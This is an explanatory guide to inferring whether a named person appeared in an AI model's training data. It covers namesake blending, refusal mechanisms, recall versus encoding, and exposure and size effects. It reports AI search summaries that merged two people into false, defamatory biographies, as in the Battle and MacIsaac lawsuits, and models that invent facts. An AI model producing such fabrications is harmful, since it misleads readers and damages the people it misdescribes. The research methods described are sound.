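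Luna's error rate fell to zero when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder that the person may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure. The task tested reading rather than recall, so the result may not carry over to recall questions. Even so, adding "not the footballer" to a question about the chemist takes only three words and reveals nothing the answer would be graded on.

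Describing the person in the prompt can also lead a model to invent details, so it is useful here too to ask about someone who doesn't exist, such as a made-up cellist with the same name.

Another approach is to ask the model for everyone with the name at once. To predict nationality, *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) asks a model to recall real people with "this exact name or a very similar name" and to include only people it is confident exist. An investigator looking for namesakes could reuse this prompt but would drop the similar names.

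A correct entry on such a list is good evidence that the model has information about that person, but an omission is weak evidence that it doesn't. When Sedova and colleagues asked models directly whether each of 49 names could mean anything else, only Llama 3 answered yes every time, although every model could describe both meanings.

Hu and colleagues' database suggests giving the model a fact about a person and asking for the name. If a model names Orrell when asked who designed a particular footbridge, it has learned about the engineer, even if it always describes the novelist when given only the name.

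### Checking each claim against each person

A common measure of accuracy, FActScore, splits a reply into single claims and reports the share that a reliable source supports. A perfect blend can score 100%, because every claim is true of somebody. Chiang and Lee therefore group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, find the real person who fits each group best, and check the whole group against that person only:

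D-FActScore = (1/|*A*|) × Σᵢ Σ *s*(*a*, *e*ᵢ)

Here *A* is the set of all claims and *e*ᵢ is the person who best fits group *i*. The inner sum runs over the claims *a* in that group, and *s* is 1 if sources about *e*ᵢ support the claim and 0 if they don't. Suppose that a model gives this account of Tamsin Orrell as if she were one woman:

| Claim | True of the novelist? | True of the engineer? |
|---|---|---|
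| Wrote *The Salt Ledger* | Yes | No |
| Born in 1971 | Yes | No |
| Lives in Leeds | Yes | Yes |
| Designed a footbridge in Hull | No | Yes |
| Won a national book prize | No | No |

Four of the five claims are true of someone, so FActScore is 0.8. Three are true of the novelist, who is the best fit, so D-FActScore is 0.6. The difference of 0.2 is the share of claims that are true only of the engineer. In human ratings of 100 biographies per model, Chiang and Lee found differences of 16 percentage points for Llama 2 13B, 9 for Tulu and 6 for ChatGPT.

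A biography that blends two people can be more useful for tracing training data than one that describes only one person. The novel and the footbridge are both hard to guess, so a model that names both without web search has very probably trained on text about both women. Living in Leeds doesn't help to tell them apart, and the prize is either made up or a fact about a third Orrell.

Blends have also led to lawsuits. According to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, Jeffery Battle, an Air Force veteran and aerospace educator, sued Microsoft after Bing's AI-assisted search merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, one of a group who tried to join the Taliban. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* quotes the text, which introduces the educator and then moves to the other man's prison sentence with the word "However". A Reason writer, whose commentary is reproduced in Slashdot's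 *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Sued for Libel Over Its AI-Induced Hallucinations*, knew of no other site that made the connection, so it probably originated in Bing's summary.

More recently, the musician Ashley MacIsaac sued Google because its AI Overview had falsely called him a sex offender, according to Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*. Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* attributes the offences to a Newfoundland man with the same surname and notes that no court has yet ruled on MacIsaac's allegations. Both products summarise search results, so neither case is evidence of what a model's training data contained.

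### How much a common name costs

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, who also co-created NameRank, tested models on 345 computer scientists. For full credit, a model had to give the person's research field and one verifiable detail, such as a paper or an employer. After controlling for citation counts, the recognition rate was 22.6% for researchers with common East Asian names and 44.6% for those with uniquely spelled names. By contrast, sharing a name reduced recognition of the German footballers in *Who's in the weights?* only "a little".

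Both results may be right. The footballers and their namesakes were all notable enough to be in the database Wikidata, and the score was the models' stated confidence. Many of the computer scientists were obscure, and the models were scored on whether they got a fact right. A namesake probably harms a model's answers more when little has been written about the person.

Some of the questions about computer scientists had no single right answer, so a model could describe a real researcher accurately and still score zero. An outside reanalysis of the study's first version flagged 86 of the 345 questions (25%) as ambiguous because OpenAlex, a database of publications, listed at least two researchers with the same name and 50 or more citations each. Li later ran a stricter check, counting only namesakes at a different institution with at least 100 citations, and flagged 59 (17%).

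Citation databases confuse namesakes too. When Li looked into a few systems researchers who had many citations but low recognition, most turned out to have the citations of namesakes in fields such as chemistry or medicine. (The text counts three such errors among four people, while the table marks two among three.)

These errors weaken the comparison of 22.6% with 44.6%. If merged records inflate the citation counts of people with common names, controlling for citations compares obscure researchers who have common names with well-cited researchers who have rarer ones, and a gap would appear even if models handled both kinds of name equally well. But Li had dropped some common names that several researchers shared, which may have made the gap smaller. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

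### Spelling variants and tokens

One person can also go by several names. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia's redirects to ask 13 models the same questions under different forms of a name. They left out names shared by several people, which separates the effect of changing a name's form from the effect of namesakes. Changes in punctuation, accents or capital letters seldom affected whether an answer was right, but aliases and abbreviations did so more often. For example, Pythia-12B correctly called David Guetta a DJ but called Jack Back, his pseudonym, an actor.

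For models whose training corpora are known, accuracy was related both to how often the form of the name used in the question appeared and to how often the person appeared under any name. Text that uses one form seems to help only partly with questions that use another. Suppose two corpora have the same number of pages about Orrell, but one mostly calls her "T. M. Orrell" and the other "Tamsin Orrell". The model trained on the second would have an advantage on questions that use her full name.

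A model that tolerates small spelling changes may mistake one person for another with a slightly different name. Wang and Song changed public figures' names by a single edit and showed them to models without context. Claude Sonnet 5.5 linked 66% of the altered names to the original person, GPT-5.6 Luna 79% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 95%. The prompt invited the models to report a resemblance, so they didn't necessarily take the two names for one person.

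The same models also produced claims of recognition for 5%, 15% and 20%, respectively, of names the researchers had made up. Some of those claims could be correct, because the researchers had removed only the names of widely documented people.

Names written in other scripts often have several English spellings. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found only marginal differences in accuracy when English prompts used transliterated names from five languages. But the questions were not about the named people, so the result is weak evidence of how well models recall someone from an unusual transliteration. Trying each established spelling and the original script is safer.

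Different models may also split the same spelling into different tokens. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* examined 497,583 first names from Florida voter records using 12 tokenizers. Of these names, 23,095 were a single token in at least one tokenizer, but only 4,052 were in all 12. DeepSeek's tokenizer had 4,998 single-token names and Aya's had 20,020. Spelling variants of a name can also be split differently. In one example, "Emily" is a single token but "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee". After adjustment for frequency and length, the odds of being a single token in at least one tokenizer were 0.42 times as high for names associated with Black Americans as for names associated with white Americans.

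It is unclear whether splitting a name into several tokens affects how well a model recalls facts about the person. Any effect would be hard to isolate, because a name that is common in a corpus is more likely both to get its own token and to appear with facts about people who have it. For open-weight models, an investigator can at least run the tokenizers on "Tamsin Orrell" first to check whether the models being compared split the name the same way.

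## Ruling out causes other than the training data

Suppose model A names *The Salt Ledger* in nine of ten answers about the novelist Tamsin Orrell, while model B names it once and otherwise replies "unknown". Chance is an unlikely explanation, but a difference in training data is only one of several that remain. The product may block her name, the two models may run under different settings, post-training may have made B more cautious, or B may have learned the fact but fail to retrieve it. It makes sense to start with the product and work inwards to the weights, because causes outside the weights are quick to check and can hide causes within them.

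### Blocked names

In December 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the assistant refused to answer or stopped working when asked about the name David Mayer. They soon found at least five other names with the same effect, according to CCM's *Why Do Some Names Cause ChatGPT to Crash?* (2024). Some users suspected censorship, and others suspected the European Union's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove information about them. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the names by mistake and kept them out of responses. "David Mayer" soon worked again, but other names still failed when CCM published its account on 5 December.

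A tool like that acts on the output without changing the weights, so the underlying model may have been able to describe all six people. Typically, the answer breaks off or an error appears just where the name would come. To check for a filter, the investigator can send the same question through the developer's programming interface, where the product's filters may not apply, or ask for the facts without the name. If "Who wrote *The Salt Ledger*?" fails but "Where does the author of *The Salt Ledger* live?" gets a normal reply, a filter is the likely cause. An open-weight model running on the investigator's own computer has no such filter unless someone adds one.

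### Search, hidden instructions and substitute models

Hidden web search has the opposite effect, because facts the assistant has looked up can pass for recall. A simple check is to ask about something newer than the model's knowledge cutoff, such as a prize that Orrell won last month. A correct answer shows that the assistant searched, but a wrong one doesn't prove that search is off, since many assistants decide for each question whether to use it. Using the programming interface without tools is therefore still safer.

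Most products also begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally can't see. If those instructions discourage the assistant from identifying people, it may decline to answer in the app but answer through the programming interface. Giving both models the same short system prompt removes this difference.

A product may pass a question to another model. The September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a ranking of models by factual recall, has an entry for Claude Fable 5 labelled "Opus 4.8 Fallback". The label suggests the older model answered some of the questions. If the interface shows which model replied, the investigator should record the model's name with each answer.

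### Reasoning mode and prompt language

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this can change what they recall. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* used scores on obscure facts to estimate how many weights closed models have. The outside reanalysis that flagged the paper's ambiguous names also compared estimates made with reasoning on and off. Under the original scoring, turning reasoning on raised the estimate for Grok 4.20 from 110 billion weights to 540 billion, and for Claude Opus 4.6 from 2.4 trillion to 5.3 trillion. Reasoning doesn't add weights, so the gap must come from what the models retrieve or how often they attempt an answer.

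Some of the gap came from the scoring. The original method subtracted points for wrong answers but raised any negative average for a difficulty level to zero, which hid many invented answers. Without that floor, the ratio between the two estimates fell from 4.9 to 3.9 for Grok and from 2.2 to 1.2 for Claude. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Hunyuan A13B scored 8 to 14 percentage points lower, because they declined to answer less often and invented more answers. Reasoning might therefore turn B's "unknown" into *The Salt Ledger* or a book that Orrell never wrote. A fair comparison would run both models with and without reasoning.

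Prompt language seems to matter less. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* repeated its test in Chinese for 240 people and things, and no group's recognition rate moved by more than 0.04. Individual models' rates changed by 0.023 on average, ignoring direction, and models from Chinese developers had no real advantage with Chinese prompts (+0.002, against −0.005 for Western models).

Individual entries moved further, by between −0.19 and +0.14, or from seven fewer models out of 36 to five more. Some of that movement is noise, since even two English wordings give different verdicts for three or four models in 36. But the largest gains were for little-known people with Chinese names, where a language effect is most plausible, so it is worth asking about such people in both languages.

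### Trained caution

If B still replies "unknown" under matched settings, post-training may have taught it to decline. Developers have good reason to train a model to decline questions about people it doesn't recognize, because it would often make up biographical details if it answered. They may also want it to decline questions about private individuals, and those replies may mention privacy.

In one example of such training, Meta's developers looked for questions that Llama 3 answered confidently but wrongly and generated refusals for them, according to Kazei (2026) in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Kazei found no equivalent stage in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. However, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do I Know This Entity?* that the Gemma 2 report mentions training data that encourages refusals.

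Ferrando and colleagues also looked for the internal mechanism. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate signals, and found that some signals were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. In the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, the main "unknown" signal was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and for Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

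Changing these signals changed the answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the assistant version of the model 100 questions about unknown names, and it normally declined only some of them. Strengthening the "unknown" signal raised refusals to nearly 100% but also made the model decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" signal slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found the signals with autoencoders trained on the base model, the model before post-training, so post-training seems to have tied refusal to a familiarity signal that already existed. Kazei reports that Lindsey and colleagues later confirmed in Claude 3.5 Haiku that signals for known names suppress refusals.

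A namesake could make this mechanism fail. If pages about the bridge engineer make "Tamsin Orrell" a familiar name, the "known" signal might suppress a correct refusal to answer a question about the novelist, and the model would then invent a literary career. This effect is inferred from the mechanism and has not been measured.

Refusals don't always result from a lack of knowledge. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, 784 questions. The model declined 147, all about events after its knowledge cutoff, and nearly every question about such events named a year. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. A recent date in the question seems to have triggered the refusals. An investigator who describes Orrell as "a novelist who won a prize in 2026" could get an "unknown" for the same reason.

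Kazei then altered the model's internal state just before it began to answer. Pushing it away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the correct answers intact. Pushing it towards refusal made its replies open like refusals, but only about a third of those replies turned out to be refusals. Kazei concludes that this signal controls how the answer opens, not the knowledge behind it. Ferrando and colleagues, however, found that the "unknown" signal also weakened the step that retrieves facts associated with a name. In either case, a model that answers "unknown" can still have stored facts about the person, but forcing it to answer may only produce an invention.

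### How much model families differ in declining

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how readily current models decline to answer. It penalises wrong answers but not refusals, and its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered 22% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 10%.

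For Gemini 4 Carbon, the page gives a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. That rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. If *r* is the percentage right, then

*r* − 0.11 × (100 − *r*) = 54

so *r* is about 59, with about 5% wrong and 37% declined or partly answered. The same arithmetic works for models in the March and April 2026 editions, where Artificial Analysis lists two Gemini 3 models and Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5.5:

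| Model | Edition | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, autumn 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, autumn 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Google's two Gemini 3 models got almost the same share right, but the later one gave little more than half as many wrong answers. The simplest explanation is that Google changed how readily the model declines to answer, although it may have changed the training data too.

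These habits are enough to create differences that look like differences in data. When Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one 11% of the time. For Claude Fable 5.1 the figure is about 69%. Suppose that neither has any information on Orrell and that both behave as they do on the benchmark. One would invent a life and the other would not with probability

0.89 × 0.69 + 0.11 × 0.31 ≈ 0.65

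even though their training data would be equally empty. The benchmark covers fields such as law, health and software, so the rates for questions about people may differ.

A model family's reputation for caution also goes out of date. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. A year later, a Claude model had the highest accuracy and declined few questions. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion weights, had the lowest hallucination rate in the September 2026 edition, at 1%. An "unknown" from a model that small is almost no evidence about what its training data contained.

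### Facts that a model stores but doesn't recall

A model may also fail to produce a fact even when it isn't declining to answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this problem. The researchers, most of them at Google, tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages. They wanted to separate facts that a model never stored in its weights from facts that it stored but couldn't recall.

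To test encoding, they recreated the setting in which the model probably met the fact. One task gives the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asks it to continue. The other gives the same passage but replaces the last sentence with a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two ran in the order of the source, such as where a band played its first show, and two ran in reverse, such as which band first played at a given club. Each model answered each question eight times. The grade for question *q* is

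*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. For a fact *f*, let *E* be the two encoding tasks and *Q* the four recall questions. Then

*f* is encoded if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one *q* in *E*

*f* is known if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for every *q* in *Q*

The encoding tests run without reasoning, so that a model can't work out an answer that it never stored. The recall tests run both with and without it. The results sort facts into five profiles:

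| Profile | Encoded? | Known? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with reasoning |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning |

Strong models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall 26 to 34% without reasoning and 11 to 12% with it. Recall failures made up over 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and an even higher share for the stronger models. Encoding failures were more common in the smallest models, such as the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3, which had failed to encode 85% of the facts.

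Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they studied, with popular facts from the most viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. A model that can't describe an obscure person may therefore still have trained on a page about that person.

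The gap between the shares of facts encoded and known depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four, so the model will fail a single question less often than the gap suggests. For encoded facts, GPT-5's direct recall was 82.9% on questions that followed the source's order and 74% on reverse questions. Every fact also came from Wikipedia, and even a rarely viewed article is more coverage than most people have. True encoding failures are probably much more common for people without an article.

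Reverse questions were no harder than forward ones when the models could choose from several answers, so the models could often recognise an answer that they failed to produce. If most pages introduce Orrell by name and then list her books, "Who is Tamsin Orrell?" is the easier direction to ask. If she appears mainly in reviews that name the novel first, a model may answer "Who wrote *The Salt Ledger*?" correctly even when it can't answer a question that gives only her name. Rewording a question without changing its direction had no significant effect in 104 comparisons.

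Reasoning can help show whether a model has encoded a fact. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), Google's shorter account of the study, reports that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 15% of those they had not encoded. A fact is therefore between 40/15 ≈ 2.7 and 65/5 = 13 times as likely to appear only with reasoning if the model had encoded it than if it had not. Starting from even odds, such a recovery raises the probability of encoding to between 73% and 93%. With reasoning on, some models also invent more, so this method works only for facts that the investigator can check.

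### Working through one case

The table sets out the tests in the order in which an investigator would normally run them:

| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Product filter | The answer breaks off or an error appears at the name | Use the programming interface, or ask without the name |
| Web search | The answer includes facts newer than the knowledge cutoff | Switch tools off and ask about a recent event |
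| System prompt or substitute model | The app and the programming interface give different answers | Use one system prompt for all models and record which model replied |
| Reasoning mode | The answer changes when reasoning is on | Run every model in both modes |
| Prompt language | The answer changes with the language | Ask in each language that pages about the person use |
| Trained caution | The model declines to state facts that it can supply in other tasks | Test the base model, with null names for comparison |
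| Failed recall | The model recognises or completes facts that it doesn't state | Use multiple choice, a passage with the answer cut off, or a reverse question |

Models can also differ in size, knowledge cutoff or use of distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and these tests don't control for those differences.

Suppose that B is an open-weight model whose developer has also released the base model. The investigator sends the question to both models through programming interfaces, with no tools and the same system prompt. A still gives nine correct answers and B gives one. Neither model shows knowledge of last month's prize, so neither appears to be searching. A receives no credit when asked about 20 invented novelists, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain its nine correct answers.

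*The Salt Ledger* appears in four of B's ten answers with reasoning on and one of ten with it off. This difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.30), so it is weak evidence that B has knowledge that only reasoning brings out.

Next, the investigator writes ten multiple-choice questions about Orrell, each with four options, and B gets eight right. If it were guessing at random, it would do that well with probability 0.0004. Her name and profession might make some options look likelier, however, so the investigator asks the same questions about an invented novelist with a similar name. B now picks the options that are true of Orrell four times out of ten. If 0.4 is the real guessing rate, the probability of eight or more right answers is

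45 × 0.4⁸ × 0.6² + 10 × 0.4⁹ × 0.6 + 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.012

That is about 30 times the first figure, though still small. Ten questions are too few to estimate the guessing rate precisely, so this is good but not conclusive evidence of storage.

The base model provides a stronger test because it has had no post-training that would teach it to decline. The investigator takes a passage about Orrell, cuts it off just before the title of the novel, and has the base model continue it eight times. It writes *The Salt Ledger* seven times. When the investigator replaces her name with the invented one, it never writes that title in eight tries. The difference gives *p* ≈ 0.001, and seven out of eight also meets Calderon and colleagues' criterion for encoding.

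B's training data therefore almost certainly linked Orrell to the novel, and its answer of "unknown" was misleading. If the assistant version of B also completes the passage, the plain question was probably too weak a cue. If it declines, trained caution more likely caused the "unknown". A's developer may still have collected more text about Orrell than B's did, since greater exposure could also make the title easier to recall. Even if B had failed every test, its corpus might have contained pages about her.

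## How often a person must appear in training text to be recalled

The more often training text states a fact about a person, the more likely a model is to recall it, but no fixed number of mentions guarantees recall. The number needed depends on the size of the model, on whether the text states the fact or only names the person, and on how much the wording varies. These factors make it hard to estimate, from what a model recalls, how much text about the person its developer collected.

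Evidence that exposure causes recall goes back to *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), in which Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned the people or things each trivia question concerned. Accuracy rose with the count, but questions about much-discussed subjects might simply have been easier. To test this, they took 100 questions from each band of counts (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted all the relevant documents from C4, a large web corpus, and trained a model on the rest. On questions that originally had many relevant documents, this model did significantly worse than one trained on the full corpus. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, and the deletions changed little.

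Each model trained on its corpus once, and the second trained for 30% fewer steps, so the deletions must have removed roughly 30% of the text. The shorter training made the second model slightly worse overall, but that is unlikely to account for the whole loss. But because the researchers deleted every relevant document, the experiment can't show how few would have been enough.

### Counting facts rather than names

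*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examines how often a fact must appear in training text to be recalled by OLMo 7B, an older relative of Olmo 3 with a public corpus. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the documents that contained both its subject and its answer, such as "France" and "Paris". The correlation between the logarithm of that count and the probability of correct recall was 0.93.

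Despite such a high correlation, one can't reliably infer from a model's answer about a single fact how often that fact appeared in its training text. Liu and colleagues found that the cut-off that best separated recalled English facts from the others was 108 documents. Predicting recall at or above the cut-off and failure below it was right for 82% of facts. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done nearly as well. Of the roughly 215 wrong predictions, only 7 involved facts that the model recalled despite a count below 108. The other 200 or so involved facts that the model got wrong even though they appeared in at least 108 documents.

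The best cut-off ranged from 12 documents for Spanish to 3,485 for Arabic. Some facts that are rare in Spanish or French text, mainly those involving names, seem to have carried over from English. The counts for these languages are also less reliable, because a search for "France" and "Paris" finds English pages as well as French ones.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained 12 small models, the largest with a billion weights, on English Wikipedia. Software labelled the people, places and things in each passage, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and distinguished those that share a name. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer was the best predictor of a correct answer, ahead of the number that mentioned either one alone and Wikipedia page views. If 200 pages mention Tamsin Orrell but only 12 of them name her novel, *The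 Salt Ledger*, the relevant count for a question about the novel is closer to 12.

Li found something similar in the 557 questions of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that came from Wikidata. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models answered 73% of questions about names correctly but only 47% of questions about founding years. For subjects with one to five editions, the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge turns up in thousands of documents, but few of them give the year it opened. Similarly, far more pages probably give Orrell's profession than her birthplace, so it wouldn't be surprising if a model could recall only her profession.

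Frequency leaves much unexplained. Gottesman and colleagues checked their largest model every 20,000 training steps to see which facts it had gained or lost. It learned 8% of the facts that had appeared only 1 to 10 times between checks, and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. Some of this may be noise in facts the model barely recalls. The form of the mentions may also matter. Among facts with more than ten joint mentions, the ones the model got right had a slightly higher share of passages that named both the subject and the answer, rather than using "he" or a title. This is only a correlation, and the researchers suggest replacing indirect mentions with names to see whether learning improves.

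*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) gave models Wikipedia passages with questions about them, then replaced the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Accuracy fell, so familiar content evidently helps models reason about a text. But for Olmo 3 7B, the size of the drop across 100 passages barely correlated with how often the original names appeared in its training mix (−0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03). Because the passages contained the answers, this result is not evidence against a link between name frequency and recall from the weights. The passages were also all about famous subjects, which made it hard to compare common names with rare ones.

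### Exposure compared with model size

LMEnt's models all trained on the same text. The larger ones did better than the smaller ones on facts with at least 100 joint mentions, but hardly better on rarer facts. Any estimate of exposure therefore has to allow for model size.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and exposure into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and scored the replies from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion weights, all of which use every weight for every token, the scores roughly followed

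quality = σ(*a* log₁₀ *P* + *b* log₁₀ *S* + *c*)

Here *P* is the number of parameters (weights) in billions, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the database OpenAlex. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fitted values are *a* = 1.48, *b* = 0.46 and *c* = −5.19. The formula explains 60% of the variance, and model size alone explains 42%.

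The first author co-founded the service that checked the references, which is a conflict of interest, so the other four authors compared its judgments with those of human reviewers. The two agreed in 94% of cases, and the service never accepted an invented reference as real.

The reasoning behind the formula is that a model has to store more concepts than it has independent directions to store them in. The concepts overlap, so retrieving one brings back its own signal plus interference from the others. If a concept appears *f* times in the corpus and the model has *N* usable directions, the model recalls it, roughly, when

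*f*^*k* > 1/√*N*

where *k* is a positive constant. More mentions raise the left side, and a larger model lowers the right. Smith and colleagues say that their data fit this account without ruling out others.

The constants show how much size matters. For a model with 70 billion weights and a topic with 10,000 papers, the formula gives

σ(1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 4 − 5.19) = σ(−0.62) ≈ 0.35

With 100,000 papers, the score rises to 0.46. Doubling the model's size instead has almost exactly the same effect. Recall could therefore differ as much between a model and one twice its size as between a topic and one with nine or ten times the literature.

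Now suppose that two models of equal size differ by 0.24, and an investigator wants to attribute the whole gap to exposure. Averaged over the 16 models, a tenfold increase in *S* goes with a rise of about 0.08, so

log₁₀(*S*₁/*S*₂) = 0.24/0.08 = 3

and one model would need a thousand times the exposure of the other. The curve is steeper in the middle, where a tenfold increase adds *b*/4, or 0.115. There the same gap would take a factor of about 120.

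Developers who draw on much the same public web are unlikely to differ that much on an ordinary topic. Smith and colleagues also report gaps of up to 0.23 between models of the same size, for reasons that neither *P* nor *S* captures. One of their examples compares the base version of Llama's 405-billion-weight model with Hermes, a further-trained version of it, so both models share a pretraining corpus. A gap of 0.24 between equal-sized models probably has other causes too, such as post-training.

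*S* is the same for every model, which weakens the calculation. *S* describes differences between topics, but the investigator is using it for differences between corpora. A topic with ten times as many papers also has more facts to state, so each fact may get much less than ten times the mentions. If mentions grew only as the square root of *S*, for example, a 120-fold difference in *S* would mean an 11-fold difference in mentions of a given fact. Heavy repetition of selected pages might produce a difference of that size.

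*S* counts the works on a topic, from 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas to about 1.2 million on climate change, and nobody has fitted the formula to biographies. The closest evidence is a check of which papers the models cited correctly. The typical paper that Llama 3.1 8B cited correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-weight base model. Larger models correctly cited less well-known papers, and they may also recall less well-known people.

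### Storage limits and the size of closed models

The number of facts a model can store has a rough upper limit. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found in controlled experiments that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even after each parameter is rounded to 8 bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365), and a short biography with ten unrelated facts of 10 bits each would take 100. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold 20 million such biographies if it held nothing else. But it also has to hold grammar, geography, programming and everything else in its corpus.

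Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* turns this limit around and estimates a model's size from the obscure facts it knows. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. Six reference models of increasing strength set the levels, and a question belongs to the level of the first model that can answer it. The highest level holds questions that none of the six could answer. In the current version, Li fitted a line to 93 open-weight models with known sizes,

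*A* = *α* log₁₀ *N* + *β*

where *A* is accuracy and *N* the number of parameters in billions. The slope *α* is 0.159, so accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The line explains 91% of the variance. For a closed model, one measures *A* and solves for *N*:

*N* = 10^((*A* − *β*)/*α*)

A small change in accuracy produces a large change in the estimated model size. One extra percentage point of accuracy multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.01/0.159), or 1.16, and ten points multiply it by more than four. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48.

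The first version estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. The outside reanalysis attributed much of that figure to the rule that raised negative scores to zero. The rule mostly helped small models, which invent more answers. This made accuracy appear to rise more slowly with size than it did, so a high score implied a much bigger model. After removing the rule and 131 questions that looked ambiguous or wrong, the reanalysis estimated about 1.5 trillion parameters.

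In reply, Li tried several combinations of scoring rules and calibration models and got anything from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion for GPT-5.5. Li agreed that a single figure had been a mistake and that the method couldn't yet reliably size closed models. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, so the rule about negative scores no longer matters. It also removes 89 ambiguous or wrong questions and reports ranges:

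| Version | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29.0 trillion |
| Outside reanalysis | 1.5 trillion | 0.3 to 8.3 trillion |
| Revised | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

The revision creates a new problem because it penalizes a refusal as much as a wrong answer. The revised estimates are 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 and 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model.

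The dispute did not overturn the findings that larger models recall more facts and that release date makes little difference. Among open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models recalled no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. If a new model recognises Orrell and its predecessor doesn't, the reason may be that the new one is larger.

Nobody outside the developer can correct for size very precisely when a model is closed. A more practical control is to ask both models about a few dozen other novelists with similar coverage. If model A does better on nearly all of them, its advantage on Orrell needs no special explanation.

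### What predicts recognition of researchers

Investigators rarely know how often a closed model's corpus mentions someone, so they use public measures of prominence instead. Citations are the obvious choice for scientists. Li compared them with the answers of 140 models about 345 computer scientists:

| Citations | Researchers | Average recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 36 | 7% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% |
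| 500–999 | 47 | 24% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% |

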